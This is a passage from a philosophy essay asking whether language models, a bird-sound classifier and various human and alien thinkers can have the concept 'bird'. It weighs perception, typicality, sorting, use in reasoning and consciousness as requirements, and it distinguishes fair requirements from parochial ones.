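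Even Cappelen and Dever don't credit every system that produces sentences. They exclude ELIZA, an early chatbot, because its ability was narrow and inflexible. They compare it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's reactions. Then they imagine a "Clever Mathematician" who proves theorems by watching an audience, adjusting to its reactions so precisely that he can prove lemmas and use them in later proofs. They conclude that at some point he is a mathematician.

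Clever Hans's success depends on an audience that knows mathematics. If the audience left, he might not be able to prove anything. The equivalent test for a language model is to ask about birds that nobody has written about, such as an invented bird called a florb, so that it can't rely on other people's answers. If it can reason about florbs from a few facts, the comparison with Hans becomes much less convincing.

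### Five requirements and six thinkers

We can test proposed requirements for having the concept on thinkers whose claim to it is clearer than a machine's. Suppose an alien finds birds by sonar, follows their migrations and discusses their habits with its friends. Suppose also that the language model has learned only from text and the classifier, like Perch 2.0, assigns species labels to recordings.

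| | Has perceived birds | Has human-like typicality | Sorts birds correctly | Uses the concept in reasoning and action | Is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person blind from birth | Yes, by hearing and touch | Perhaps not | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Small child | Yes | Perhaps | Mostly, but may include bats | Yes | Yes |
| Ornithologist | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sonar alien | Yes, by echoes | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
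| Bird-sound classifier | Only in recordings | No | By species, with no class "bird" | No | Very unlikely |
| Language model | No | It can imitate human ratings | From descriptions | Reasoning yes, action only through tools | Disputed |

Requiring a thinker to have *perceived birds* excludes the blind person and the alien if perceiving means seeing. If any sense counts, both meet the requirement, but the classifier also comes close to meeting it. Even then, the requirement may be too strict. A girl who grew up on a spaceship without birds could learn about them from books and conversation, and most of us would say she had the concept. But she would have perceived people, food and furniture, so her case doesn't show that a thinker could have the concept without perceiving anything.

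*Human-like typicality* is a much worse requirement. It could exclude an ornithologist who thinks a vulture is as good an example of a bird as a robin. It could also exclude the alien, who might consider owls especially typical because their soft feathers return a distinctive echo. Rosch's ratings came from American students, so it isn't clear which humans the alien should resemble. The requirement also admits too much, since a printed list of Rosch's ratings would meet it.

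A strict version of *correct sorting* excludes the child who calls a bat a bird, although we correct her because we think she has misapplied the concept. It also includes too much. Shea points out that English speakers hear "r" and "l" as different sounds but may have no concept of those sounds that they can use in deliberate thought. The classifier's ability to tell a wren from a robin may be similar, since it can give the right label but can't use it to work out anything else about the bird. Margolis, in *Some Roles for Language in Concept-Driven Thinking*, agrees with Shea that research on concepts has focused too narrowly on categorization.

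*Use in reasoning and action* is a better criterion. All four thinkers we would credit with the concept meet it, and the classifier doesn't. We still have to say how much reasoning is enough, because even ZOOKEEPER can infer that an animal is a bird. But ZOOKEEPER can only apply the rules its programmer typed in, whereas a child can use what she knows about birds in situations nobody prepared her for, such as deciding whether to leave her sandwich on a bench near some gulls.

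We also have to say what counts as action. Block imagines someone so badly burned that she communicates by producing electrical patterns in her brain, which others read as Morse code. She hasn't lost her concept of a bird, so action can't require working limbs. But if sending messages is enough, a language model that can order birdseed online acts too. A critic may reply that the burned woman wants the birds to be fed, while the model only carries out a request. That difference matters if concepts have to serve a thinker's own goals, but the critic would need to explain why they have to and show that the model has no goals of its own.

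All the people in the table meet the *conscious experience* requirement and, as far as we know, neither machine does. Requiring a liver would divide them the same way, so this division doesn't show that consciousness matters. To show that, someone has to explain what would be wrong with a concept that worked in every other way but belonged to a thinker with no experiences. Harnad's view that understanding feels like something begins to explain this, though people who disagree about machines will probably disagree about that too. Consciousness also isn't enough by itself, since a hen may well be conscious without having a concept of a hawk.

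### Fair and parochial requirements

A requirement is parochial if it turns the way people happen to do something into a condition for doing it at all. We can spot such a requirement by letting the alien set the test. It might say that we can't have a concept of a bird because we have never felt an echo from one. We would answer that we find out about birds in other ways. If that is a good answer for us, we should accept it from a machine too, provided the machine really does find out about birds in other ways. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point by imagining aliens with perfect memories who conclude that humans are mindless because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago.

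A fair requirement for having the concept "bird" concerns what the concept enables a thinker to do. Requiring a machine to have eyes is parochial, but it is fair to require that it be able to use what it learns about one bird when it thinks about another, because a thinker who couldn't do this would hardly be thinking of them as birds. A critic must also apply the requirement just as strictly to people, under comparable conditions, and say in advance what would meet it. Otherwise the critic can replace each test the machine passes with a harder one.

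It is fair to point out that a text-only model can't recognize the bird on the wire. Adding a camera may remove that failure, but until then it limits what the model can do with its concept, if it has one. It is also fair to doubt a model that answers questions about robins well but can't apply the same knowledge to an unfamiliar species. These doubts aren't chauvinism, because an alien with the same failures would deserve them too.

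Shea's rich definition would exclude current language models, but it might also exclude young children, since Shea lists them among those who would qualify under the narrow definition. Someone who uses the rich definition to deny that a model has a concept of a bird may have to say the same about a toddler chasing pigeons. If that seems wrong, the critic needs another reason to treat the two differently. The obvious one is that the toddler is in contact with pigeons and wants to catch one. The critic would then have to defend contact or wanting as a requirement for having a concept, and could no longer rely on the toddler's working memory or self-control.
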